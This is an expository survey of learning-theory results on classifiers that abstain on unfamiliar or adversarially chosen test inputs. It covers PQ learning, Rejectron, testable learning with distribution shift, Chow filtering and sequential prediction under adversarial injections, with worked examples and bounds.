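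Finding the best pair requires a stronger ERM routine, which searches over disagreements between two classifiers. URejectron may also reject inputs whose label is certain. If the training inputs at 4 and 6 both have label 1, every interval that fits the labels contains 5. Rejectron therefore accepts 5, but URejectron may reject it if many test inputs lie between 4 and 6.

Training one member of H to tell test inputs from training inputs, then rejecting whatever is clearly a test input, would be simpler but isn't enough in general. For halfspaces, a dense cluster of test inputs can lie among the training inputs, where no single halfspace separates them. Two halfspaces that disagree on the cluster can still single it out.

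### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless used the simple approach in their experiment, because the task had eight labels and a single distinguisher turned out to be good enough. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters from EMNIST, a standard collection of handwriting. Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them new images of lower-case letters from the same source. In the natural set, the other half were capitals. In the adversarial set, the other half came from an adversary that found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 intensity levels.

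For both sets, some threshold for the distinguisher gave a low rejection rate on ordinary letters and few errors on the accepted test images. The comparison was SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when it is unsure, which never uses unlabelled test inputs:

| Test set | Rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| With capital letters | 45.89% | 0.81% |
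| With adversarial copies | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handles capitals well because each one looks unusual on its own. Each copy looks like an ordinary letter, so the copies can be detected only by how many there are. The 76.78% figure seems too high for the whole adversarial set. SelectiveNet accepted about 76% of the inputs, and half of the set were copies, so copies can be at most 66% of the accepted inputs. The figure probably describes the copies alone.

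This was an easy test for the distinguisher, because half of the adversarial set consisted of near-duplicates of eight images. However, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the method performed poorly in a practical deep-learning setting under strong attacks, including one that is especially effective against defences that use the test inputs. They still consider combining abstention with the use of test inputs promising, and propose another way to do it.

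*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) lists three practical obstacles to Rejectron. It handles only two labels, its artificial dataset has on the order of n² examples, and nothing controls overfitting. For the 56,000 letters, the dataset would have about 3 billion entries, although giving each training example a higher weight avoids having to copy it. Overfitting is harder to fix. A large network can fit its training data and still learn to disagree with h on almost any test inputs, including ones no adversary chose, so Rejectron could reject nearly everything.

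Ginsberg and colleagues used the idea to build an alarm for the whole test batch. They train one group of networks to disagree with h on the test batch and another to disagree with h on honest inputs held out from training. If the first group disagrees with h much more often, the test inputs have probably changed in a way that matters for h. The alarm can work with as few as ten test inputs, but it does not identify which ones to reject.

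### If the true rule changes or lies outside the class

PQ learning assumes that the same rule labels the training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this reasonable for illegal images, because US law defines them by the image alone, but they note that the law could change. If it did, a picture that was legal during training might be illegal at test time. The learner would accept it and misclassify it, and could not detect the change from unlabelled test inputs.

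The true rule must also belong to H. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best classifier in H instead has an error rate of up to η on both the training and test distributions, then rej_P + err_Q can be at least √(η/8), regardless of the amount of data.

To see where the square root comes from, take η = 1% and ten inputs, each with probability 1% under P. All ten have label 0 in training. Under the test distribution Q, the ten are equally likely, and one of them, chosen at random, has label 1. A classifier that gives label 1 only to that input makes no errors on Q and has an error of 1% on P. The learner doesn't know which input it is. It can reject all ten, which is 10% of P, or answer 0 on all ten and be wrong on 10% of Q.

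Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit if the learner knows η and lowers the weight on the training examples accordingly. For η = 1%, the guarantee approaches 30% errors and 57% rejections as the sample grows, which is of little practical use.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a sharper guarantee for certain classes and training distributions. It also allows the labelling rule to change between training and testing. The benchmark is the classifier in H with the lowest sum of training error e_train and test error e_test. If the learner may reject a fraction r of P, its error on accepted test inputs is at most

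e_test + (e_train + e_min)/r + ε,

where e_min is the lowest training error in the class. If all three errors are 1%, the bound is 21% for r = 10% and 11% for r = 20%, plus ε. The training errors are more costly because the test inputs may be concentrated exactly where the training labels are misleading.

Purely random label noise is less damaging. Suppose each training label is wrong with a probability that may vary from input to input but stays below a limit under 1/2. The learner can then use a separate, larger sample to correct the labels of its n training inputs before it runs Rejectron, and it achieves the original guarantee, measured against the true rule. But the proof requires the corrected labels to be right on all n inputs, so the extra sample is on the order of dn² examples. For intervals with n = 10,000, noise of up to 10% and δ = 0.05, this is over 100 billion examples, ignoring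 constants and logarithms.

### If there is no test batch or abstaining is harmful

Some applications produce test inputs in batches. An image filter that has to answer immediately could still run Rejectron every night and send the rejected images to a reviewer. Finding a group of unusual lung scans would also be useful even a week late. But the guarantee covers only the batch the learner has examined or future inputs from the same Q. Once S is fixed, an adversary can look for an accepted input that the classifier mislabels and repeat it in the next batch, so the learner has to choose S again for each new batch. Other methods deal with unrestricted examples that arrive one at a time.

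*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions, such as those of a self-driving car. The learner imitates an expert from recorded demonstrations and stops as soon as one of several policies consistent with those demonstrations would act differently. The method also needs recordings of what the expert encountered in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such recordings may not exist before deployment.

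Their experiments used five simulated environments and let the expert take over whenever the learner stopped. In a pendulum task with a heavier pendulum, these takeovers closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the learner and the expert, and the learner stopped in only 2.4% of episodes in the original environment. For a walking robot with weaker motors, they closed 51% of the gap. When the change was a single shove at the start, they closed none of it, because the robot's later states resembled those in training. A simpler rule based on disagreement within an ensemble did about equally well in four of the five environments.

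The theory limits how often the learner stops in the training environment, but in a very different environment the learner may stop in nearly every episode. The same is true of Rejectron, which may reject almost all of Q. This is acceptable if a person can review the rejected inputs, but it can also be harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training photographs mostly showed people with light skin. A selective classifier might instead reject most photographs of dark-skinned people, which would also be unfair. In such cases, the researchers advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

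### Abstaining at a fixed cost

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, count abstentions on the test inputs and give each a fixed cost α, while an error costs 1. C. K. Chow introduced this way of scoring abstentions in 1957. If the adversary replaces some of the n honest test inputs, the average loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

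α × (share of inputs replaced) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The first term is the loss that would result from abstaining on exactly the replaced inputs, although the learner is not told which ones they are. The second is an ordinary learning bound, with d/n in place of √(d/n).

The method first trains h by ERM. It then chooses where to abstain to minimize the worst loss h could incur if the true rule were any classifier in H that fits the training data. The learner has all the information needed to make this choice, and can do so efficiently with an ERM routine and the same label-reversing trick.

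The proof compares this choice with abstaining on exactly the replaced inputs. The remaining inputs would then all be original ones, on which every classifier that fits the training data nearly agrees with h, so the worst-case loss would be at most the bound above. The learner's choice has a worst-case loss no higher than that. Since the true rule is one of the classifiers the learner considered, the actual loss of the learner's choice is also within the bound.

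For intervals with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 2.6% when the adversary replaces 20% of the test inputs. Rejectron's guarantees give a weaker bound of about 7%, even with the best choice of ε.

If the test inputs come from a distribution Q, the expected loss is at most α·TV(P, Q) plus a term on the order of d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Kalai and Kanade also prove a tighter bound for cases where Q mostly gives more weight to inputs that P also produces. For example, if P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1/2], TV(P, Q) is 1/2, but no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P. The tighter bound is then twice the bound for Q = P, and abstaining adds nothing to it.

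These results for a fixed Q limit the average loss over many batches. In a single batch, the number of inputs from unfamiliar regions varies by chance. If half of Q lies in those regions, the number in a batch of 10,000 typically differs from the expected 5,000 by about 50. No method can avoid the resulting variation in the loss, which is on the order of α/√n.

The lower bound of order √(d/n) holds for PQ learning but does not apply here, because the benchmark is different. In the example with P uniform over 80,000 numbers and Q over 400, the statistical distance is 0.995, so the fixed-cost guarantee allows an expected loss of at least 0.995α. Abstaining on every test input gives a loss of α, only 0.005α more. A learner that always abstains can therefore meet the guarantee when P and Q barely overlap.

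## The computational cost of abstaining correctly

Rejectron needs an ERM routine that can handle contradictory labels, which may be intractable even for a class that is easy to learn from correct labels. Conjunctions are one such class. A conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. A learner with correct labels can keep every bit that is 1 in all the examples labelled 1, but finding the conjunction with the fewest errors on contradictory labels is NP-hard. Kalai and Kanade therefore asked whether a PQ learner could work with something weaker than ERM.

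### Avoiding one kind of error

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* proves that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors. Kalai, Kanade and Yishay Mansour defined reliable learning in 2012 for applications where one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as a spam filter that must not block legitimate messages. The labels may be arbitrary. A positive reliable learner may raise a false alarm, giving label 1 to an example labelled 0, with probability at most ε. Its rate of missed 1s may be at most ε higher than that of the best classifier in H with no false alarms. A negative reliable learner does the same with the labels swapped, and reliable learning requires both.

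The PQ learner, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier c on the labelled examples from P. It then handles the inputs that c labels 0 and those that c labels 1 separately. On the 0 side, it combines training examples, with their true labels, and test inputs, all labelled 1. It runs a positive reliable learner on this mixture to get a classifier that assigns label 1 to many test inputs but to hardly any training inputs whose label is 0. Slice-and-Dice rejects everything this classifier labels 1 and repeats the search on the rest, for at most on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) rounds. If H is the class of intervals and all training labels are 0, each round rejects a gap between training inputs that contains many test inputs, much as Rejectron does.

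The search does not stop too early because the reliable learner must do nearly as well as the true rule f. On the mixture, f raises no false alarms, and it gives label 1 to every remaining test input that c wrongly labels 0. So once the learner finds few inputs to reject, few of these errors remain.

Splitting the inputs by c's label is essential. Suppose H is the set of halfspaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. The training inputs are at u and −u, and the test inputs are at u, −u, v and −v. The learner has to reject v and −v, because the training labels give no information about them. But every classifier in H gives v and −v opposite labels, so none can separate both of them from u and −u. The inputs that c labels 0 include only one point from each pair, and a halfspace in H can separate those two points.

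Conversely, we can build a positive reliable learner from a PQ learner. We give the PQ learner the examples labelled 0 as training data and the examples labelled 1, without their labels, as test inputs. We answer 1 wherever it answers 1 or rejects. The PQ learner rejects few training inputs, so false alarms are rare, and it makes few errors on the test inputs, so few 1s are missed.

The theorem assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q, while Rejectron's guarantee covers any batch, including one chosen by an adversary who has seen the training data. The learner can partly close this gap if it can collect fresh training examples after the batch is fixed. It can then treat the batch as Q and draw inputs from it at random, so err_Q becomes the share of the batch that it accepts and mislabels.

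### Parities, conjunctions and linear regression

PQ learning can be easy where ERM seems intractable. One example is learning parity rules, which test whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. ERM would have to solve learning parity with noise. A PQ learner can avoid that problem by answering only on inputs that are sums of training inputs, added bit by bit modulo 2, and rejecting all others. The label of each such input is the sum, modulo 2, of the labels of those training inputs.

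With n training examples of p bits each, this rule rejects an honest input with probability at most p/(n + 1), because at most p of any n + 1 inputs can fail to be sums of the others. For 100 bits and 10,000 examples, that is less than 1%. The rule is built from the training examples alone and never makes an error, so it also withstands a fully adversarial batch.

Conjunctions are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but probably hard to PQ learn. PQ learning them requires positive reliable learning, which would also yield a learner for DNF formulas, which join conjunctions with "or", as in "(A and B) or (C and not D)". No conjunction in the formula is true on an example labelled 0, and if there are s conjunctions, at least one is true on at least 1/s of the examples labelled 1. A reliable learner would find a classifier about as good as that conjunction, and boosting would combine such weak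 classifiers into an accurate one. Whether an efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas has been an open question since Valiant posed it in 1984.

Kalai and Kanade's fixed-cost method also needs ERM for classification, but they give a polynomial-time version for linear regression. This version assumes that the average outcome is a linear function of the input, with inputs and coefficients of length at most 1. The hard step is to find, among the linear functions that fit the training data, the one that disagrees most with the learner's predictions on the test inputs. This problem is non-convex, but efficient algorithms are known for problems of its type. If abstaining costs α and the test inputs are draws from Q, the expected squared error plus abstention cost is at most α·TV(P, Q) plus a term on the order of log n/√n.

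### Refusing the whole test set

In 2024, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan proposed testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), a task that seems easier. The learner again gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It either refuses the whole test set or outputs a classifier whose error on Q is at most ε. If P and Q are the same, it must accept the test set with high probability.

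The mushroom classifier was trained on 100 species and tested on nine of them and a new one in equal shares. A PQ learner can reject the new species and classify the rest. A TDS learner with an error limit of 5% has to refuse the whole test set, because the new species makes up 10% of it and guessing could push the error over the limit. It could refuse even without the new species, because the distribution over nine species differs from the training distribution over 100. An adversary could exploit this by adding a few strange inputs to every batch, which might make the learner refuse every batch.

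A PQ learner can easily be turned into a TDS learner that refuses the test set whenever the PQ learner would reject too many inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the surprising converse, that any TDS learner that works for every P and Q can be used to build a PQ learner for the same class with only polynomially more time and data.

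The proof turns a learner that refuses whole batches into a test of single inputs. Suppose the learner accepts 99% of batches of 1,000 inputs from P but 49% of batches from Q. If we replace the inputs in a batch from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so some replacement lowers it by at least 0.05 points. With the other 999 inputs held fixed, the learner's decision becomes a test of the remaining input that accepts inputs from P slightly more often than inputs from Q.

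To strengthen this weak test, the PQ learner sends each input through a network of such tests. Inputs from P drift slightly to one side and inputs from Q to the other. With batches of size m, the drift per step is on the order of 1/m, so it takes on the order of m² steps, times a logarithm, to stand out from chance. At each node, the learner considers only the inputs that reach it:

- **Few inputs from P arrive:** the learner rejects everything that reaches the node.
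- **Few inputs from Q arrive:** it can give any answer, since errors there hardly matter.
- **The TDS learner accepts:** it uses the resulting classifier for the inputs at that node.
- **The TDS learner refuses:** it builds a new weak test and sends the inputs on.

Standard boosting would not work here because it reweights the inputs. If the TDS learner accepted the reweighted data, its classifier would be accurate only under those weights.

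Klivans and colleagues prove a similar result for imperfect labels, where the running time grows by a factor of roughly m⁶. That factor is about 10¹⁸ for m = 1,000, so the theorem is mainly useful for transferring hardness results. TDS learning of conjunctions without assumptions on P is as hard as learning DNF formulas, and Klivans and colleagues still describe DNF learning as an open problem. For halfspaces, TDS learning with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces, and nobody has an efficient algorithm even for intersections of two halfspaces. Like Slice-and-Dice, the reduction assumes independent draws from Q.

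### Halfspaces with membership queries

Klivans and colleagues avoid this hardness by letting the learner make membership queries, which return the true label of any point it chooses, before it sees the test set. Halfspaces in p dimensions are then PQ learnable in time polynomial in p, 1/ε and log(1/δ), with no assumption on P or Q.

Suppose the classifier is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to an unknown unit vector w. The learner estimates the direction w by querying random Gaussian points, reversing the sign of those labelled 0, and averaging them all. If the estimate is within γ/3 of w, the halfspace it defines correctly labels every input of length 1 that lies at least 2γ/3 from its boundary. The learner accepts only those inputs.

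Most of P may lie closer to the boundary than that. The learner therefore applies a Forster transform, a linear change of coordinates followed by rescaling every input to length 1. Sometimes it must first restrict itself to a subspace that contains many of the training inputs. The transform spreads these inputs out enough that, whatever the boundary is, a noticeable share of them lies far from it. The learner then repeats the process on the training inputs it has not yet accepted. In each round it accepts at least a fraction 1/(4p) of those remaining, so after about 4p·ln(2/ε) rounds at most a fraction ε/2 of the training inputs is left.

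With probability at least 1 − δ, the final classifier correctly labels every input it accepts. The guarantee therefore holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses every test input, and the learner needs no test inputs.

The algorithm's main weakness is the number and kind of queries it makes. For 100 dimensions, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the algorithm as written makes up to about three trillion queries, though part of this comes from constants that are looser than necessary. Somebody also has to label points that may look nothing like real inputs. A random Gaussian image is just noise, so asking whether it shows a dog makes little sense. The learner cannot simply keep its queries near the origin, because an earlier result shows that learning with no errors on accepted inputs can take exponentially many queries if they must all lie in a bounded ball.

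### When the training distribution is known to be simple

Other algorithms need no queries but assume that P has a convenient form, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, while Q can still be anything. Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave the first efficient PQ learners of this kind in 2024. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended them to many more classes in 2026 using iterative Chow filtering.

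Both approaches rely on sandwiching polynomials. For each rule f in H, there must be a low-degree polynomial that is at least f(x) for every input x and another that is at most f(x), with a small average gap between them under P. For example, if f is a conjunction of 40 bits and P is uniform over bit strings, the product of the first ten of those bits is never below f, the constant 0 is never above it, and the average gap is less than 1/1,000.

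These polynomials connect P to test inputs that P never produces. Suppose a classifier h has low training error, and consider the inputs where h answers 0 but f is 1. The upper polynomial is at least 1 on each of them, so its average over the region where h answers 0 limits how common these errors are. If that average is at most ten times as high on accepted test inputs as on training inputs, these errors are at most about ten times as common too. The lower polynomial limits the errors where h answers 1 but f is 0 in the same way.

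The learner doesn't know f or its polynomials, so iterative Chow filtering enforces the condition for all low-degree polynomials at once:

1. Fit h to the training data by polynomial regression.
2. Use convex optimization to find a polynomial whose average size, over inputs with one particular label from h, is small on training inputs but large on the accepted test inputs.
3. If there is none, stop.
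4. Otherwise, find a cutoff such that inputs with that label and a polynomial value above the cutoff are at least 1/r times as common in the test set as in training. Reject them all and return to step 2.

The rejected test inputs cannot total more than 100%, so the rejected training inputs total at most about r. The averages in step 2 combine h with a polynomial. They are a form of Chow parameters, which give the method its name. The 2024 algorithm removed outliers by comparing polynomial averages without using h. It also required the average squared gap between the polynomials to be small and their coefficients to be bounded. For some classes, the known polynomials that meet this stricter condition have much higher degrees.

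The filter allows for a factor of 1/r because requiring exact agreement would be too strict. If P is uniform between −1 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1, the classifier with threshold 0 outputs 1 on half of the training inputs but on all test inputs. No selector that accepts most of P can remove this difference. With r = 10%, the filter allows it because positive inputs are only twice as common under Q as under P, which is within the permitted factor of 10.

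Chandrasekaran and colleagues give these running times for p-dimensional inputs, with the error and rejection limits held constant:

| Class | Training inputs | 2026 running time | Best earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic boundaries | uniform bits | polynomial in p | 2^O(p) |
| Polynomial boundaries of fixed degree | Gaussian | polynomial in p | exponential in a power of p |
| Any function of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave | polynomial in p | none |
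| DNF formulas with s terms | uniform bits | p^O(log² s) | about p^√s |

The theorem also requires P to be hypercontractive, which means low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussians, other log-concave distributions and independent bits qualify.

The running time is polynomial in p^k, where k is the degree of the sandwiching polynomials. Calling this "polynomial" can be misleading, because the exponent grows rapidly as ε and r shrink. With ε = r = 10%, k is 10 for conjunctions on uniform bits, and a polynomial of that degree on 100 bits has about 20 trillion coefficients. The bound on k is on the order of 10,000 for halfspaces and 10^18 for quadratic boundaries on uniform bits, ignoring constants and logarithms.

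Chandrasekaran and colleagues state their theorem for independent draws from Q, but their proof also covers an adversarial batch if the true rule belongs to H. The sandwiching polynomials of the true rule don't depend on the batch, and the filter stops only when the condition holds on the batch, whatever it contains. The proof uses the randomness of the test inputs only to extend the guarantee to future draws from Q. The limit on rejections from P depends only on the training sample.

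### Tolerating small shifts

A basic TDS learner may refuse a test set because of a trivial difference between P and Q. Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) also studied tolerant TDS learners, which must accept whenever the statistical distance between P and Q is at most θ, and showed that any PQ learner can be converted into one. The tolerant learner measures the share of test inputs the PQ learner would reject, accepts the test set if that share is at most slightly above r + θ, and counts the rejected inputs as possible errors.

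This conversion gives a weak guarantee when labels are imperfect. If the best classifier has an error of 1% on both P and Q, and θ is 1%, then the conversion combined with iterative Chow filtering guarantees a test error of about 30% even with the best choice of r. A small r makes the error bound on accepted inputs large, and a large r allows many rejections. Chandrasekaran and colleagues analyse the filter directly and show that it rejects little of P when P and Q are close, even if the averages may differ by only a factor of two. Their analysis lowers the bound in this example to about 7%.

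### A benchmark without test labels

With imperfect labels, any guarantee must be relative to some benchmark. The usual benchmark is λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that a single classifier in H can achieve. Standard TDS learners guarantee a test error of at most λ plus the lowest training error in H, plus ε. If the training and test distributions are the same and the best classifier errs on 10% of examples, λ is 20% and the guarantee is 30% plus ε, whereas an ordinary agnostic learner would guarantee 10% plus ε.

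Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra training-error term. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h is the largest value, over all f in H, of

P_test[ h(x) ≠ f(x) ] − P_train[ f(x) ≠ y ].

If, for each f, the rate at which h disagrees with f on the test inputs is at most ε higher than the rate at which f disagrees with the training labels, then the test error of h is at most λ + ε, however the test inputs are labelled. The learner can estimate both disagreement rates, since neither depends on the test labels.

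Achieving this may require a randomized classifier. Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and 30% of training labels are 1, regardless of the input. The table compares the training-optimal choice with a classifier that answers 1 on a random 30% of inputs:

| Test labels | λ | Error of "always 0" | Error of the random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | 60% | 30% | 42% |
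| all 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| all 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |

"Always 0" exceeds λ by 30 points in the last row, while the random classifier never exceeds it. But the random classifier does worse than "Always 0" in the first two rows, including the one where nothing has changed. The new benchmark improves the guarantee against the least favourable labels, but a user who expects the labels to stay roughly the same may prefer the old classifier.

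Stavropoulos accordingly redefines agnostic TDS learning so that the learner must either refuse the test set or achieve a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε, and must still accept when the input distributions agree. For classes with sandwiching polynomials, the learner can build h by repeatedly calling an agnostic learner on the training data, then refuse if the Chow parameters of h differ between training and test inputs. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, this takes time of about p^(1/ε²). The guarantee assumes independent draws from Q, and the learner may again refuse everything after a small change.

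Under the new definition, TDS learning is at least as hard as agnostic learning. When P and Q agree, an efficient procedure can turn h into an agnostic learner's output, with excess error on the order of √ε. Statistical-query algorithms need time p^Ω(1/e²) to learn halfspaces agnostically with excess error e. Substituting √ε for e gives a lower bound of p^Ω(1/ε) for TDS learning. The best lower bound under the old definition had only log(1/ε) in the exponent, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds is now much smaller.

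## Unrestricted examples arriving one at a time

Rejectron detects suspicious inputs by how many fall in the same gap, so it needs a batch. A filter that has to answer immediately sees one input at a time, but it may receive the correct label after each answer, so it can learn from its mistakes.

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true rule is a threshold. If the inputs are drawn at random, a learner that fits a threshold to the examples so far makes on the order of log T mistakes in T rounds. An adversary who chooses the inputs can force a mistake in every round by picking a number between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Thresholds have VC dimension d = 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, so a finite VC dimension is not enough to limit mistakes when an adversary chooses the inputs.

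A learner that abstains in this gap makes no mistakes, and honest inputs rarely fall there. The latest of n honest inputs can fall in the gap only if it is the closest of them to the true threshold on its side. At most two of the n inputs can be the closest on their side, so the probability is at most 2/n. Over 10,000 honest inputs, the learner therefore abstains fewer than 20 times on average. The adversary can make the learner abstain on any number of the adversary's own inputs, but that harms no honest user.

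### The injection model

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, turned this idea into a general model. The adversary first fixes the honest distribution and a true rule in H. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets through a fresh honest draw, which it has not yet seen.
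2. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains.
3. The learner receives the correct label, but never finds out whether the adversary inserted the input.

Wrong answers count as errors in every round, while abstentions count only on honest inputs. The adversary can insert any number of inputs. Heinzler (2025) notes in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner can count its mistakes but not its abstention errors. Inserted inputs also become training examples, so the adversary attacks training and testing at once.

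Abstaining whenever the remaining classifiers disagree works for thresholds but not for intervals, where a learner that has seen only the label 0 would abstain nearly every time. It does better by answering 0 until it makes a mistake. The mistake reveals a point inside the interval, and the learner can then treat each end as a threshold.

### Measuring what a mistake would teach

Goel and colleagues extend this reasoning to every class of finite VC dimension when the honest distribution is known. Let V be the set of classifiers that fit all the labels so far, and let ρ_k be the probability that classifiers in V can label k fresh honest inputs in all 2^k ways. Then ρ_1 is the probability that classifiers in V disagree on a fresh honest input.

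The learner uses the largest k for which ρ_k is above T^(−k). For each new input, it calculates what ρ_k would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake reduces ρ_k by at least 40%. Once ρ_1 is at most 1/T, the learner abstains wherever the classifiers in V disagree.

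Suppose the true rule is an interval, honest inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and T = 1,000. Suppose also that the learner has located the left end to within 0.000001 and the right end to within 0.3. Two fresh inputs can take all four labellings only if one falls in each gap, so ρ_2 is 0.0000006. This is below T^(−2), which is 0.000001, so the learner works at level 1, where ρ_1 is about 0.3.

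- **An input in the middle of the wide gap:** Either label would halve ρ_1, so the learner answers.
- **An input in the tiny gap:** Either label would leave ρ_1 almost unchanged, so the learner abstains. If it answered, the adversary could keep causing mistakes there that teach it almost nothing. An honest input lands in this gap with probability one in a million.

The general proof that honest abstentions are rare considers k fresh inputs. If V can still label them in every way whichever label x receives, then V can label x and the k inputs together in every way. Let p be the probability of this event over the k inputs. The two values that ρ_k could take after x is labeled therefore sum to at most the current ρ_k plus p. An abstention requires p to be at least 0.2ρ_k. When x is honest, p averages ρ_(k+1), so by Markov's inequality the probability of an abstention is at most 5ρ_(k+1)/ρ_k,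 which is below 5/T at the working level.

Goel and colleagues add this up separately for every level and get at most 6d expected abstentions on honest inputs. Each round belongs to only one level, so the same argument gives at most 5 expected abstentions in total. The number of mistakes is on the order of d² log T, because level k allows about 2k·ln T of them. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 1,500 mistakes.

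They conjectured that the dependence on d should be linear, and Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. Instead of starting a new count at every level, they track a single sum:

ρ_0 + T·ρ_1 + T²·ρ_2 + … + T^d·ρ_d.

Here ρ_0 is 1, because the true rule always remains in V. The sum starts at no more than (1 + T)^d and never falls below 1. The learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of the sum, so each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The learner therefore makes at most d·ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes, or about 480 in the same example, and abstains on at most two honest inputs in expectation.

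### When the honest distribution is unknown

Without the distribution, the learner cannot calculate ρ_k, and estimating it from past inputs is unsafe. One possible estimate of ρ_1 is the share of past examples whose label would become uncertain if the learner forgot that example. But the adversary can insert many copies of one example. Forgetting one copy changes nothing, so the share falls towards zero and the learner seems more certain without having learned anything.

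For classes with d = 1, Goel and colleagues use the number of such examples instead of the share. Their learner answers an uncertain input only if a mistake would settle at least α past examples. Each round adds at most one unsettled example, so the learner makes on the order of T/α mistakes. It abstains on honest inputs on the order of α log T times. With the best α, both counts are on the order of √(T log T), or about 3,700 for a million rounds. A similar method works for boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

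This is far more than a learner needs when it knows the distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a large gap is unavoidable even for d = 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each classifier gives label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf. With a million rounds, for example, every node has 1,000 children, and the rounds form 1,000 blocks of 1,000. All inputs in a block are random children of one node on the correct classifier's path, and the next block uses the next node on that path. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are drawn from the distribution, and the adversary inserts all the others.

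When a child appears for the first time and the child on the true path has not yet appeared, the new child's label is 1 with probability at least 1/1,000, so any answer is wrong with at least that probability. Abstaining counts as an error only if the block is honest, which has probability 1/1,000, so it adds 1/1,000 of an error on average. About 43% of rounds are like this, so every learner has an expected total of at least about 430 errors. A learner that knows the honest distribution can keep that total to at most about 50.

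Only 1,000 of the million inputs in this example are honest. A learner could abstain on all 1,000 and still meet a bound of order √T, so such bounds are informative only when the number of honest inputs is much larger than √T.

The best upper bound depends on whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive. An oblivious adversary fixes all its insertions in advance, while an adaptive one can react to the learner and to earlier honest inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee against oblivious adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension d. They train a separate learner for every small set of rounds, treating that set as entirely honest, and let the learners vote. At least one of the sets is in fact honest. For any α up to 1/3, their method makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) abstentions on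 honest inputs, up to logarithms. They also proved that, for some class with d = 1, every learner must make on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) abstentions on honest inputs.

Blanchard and colleagues closed the remaining gap for oblivious adversaries. They give weight β^k to each set of k past examples that could jointly take every labelling if the learner forgot their labels. A new example increases the total weight by at most a factor of 1 + β, while a mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. This limits mistakes to the order of βT. With a refinement that gives older examples more weight, honest abstentions are on the order of d/β. Choosing β = √(d/T) makes both quantities on the order of √(dT), which matches the order of their lower bound.

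The table gives the total of mistakes and honest abstentions, without constants and logarithms:

| Honest distribution and adversary | 2023 | February 2026 | Blanchard and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, adaptive | d² | – | d |
| Unknown, oblivious, any class | √T, only for d = 1 | d²·T^(3/4) | √(dT) |
| Unknown, adaptive, halfspaces in p dimensions | – | p^4.67·T^(3/4), or T^(2/3) for p = 2 | p^5·√T |

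The logarithms matter in the last row. The mistake bound from November contains the term p^5·(ln T)^5, which even in the plane is about 16 million for a million rounds. The T^(2/3) bound of Edelman and Goel is more useful at that scale. For adaptive adversaries and arbitrary classes of finite VC dimension, no known guarantee grows more slowly than T.

None of these general methods is practical. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the weighted count could involve about 10^53 sets of ten examples.

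### If inserted inputs can have wrong labels

The assumption of correct labels fits some applications well. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. Running the program soon shows the right branch, even if an adversary chose the input. The assumption is less safe for a spam filter that relies on users' reports, because those reports can be wrong.

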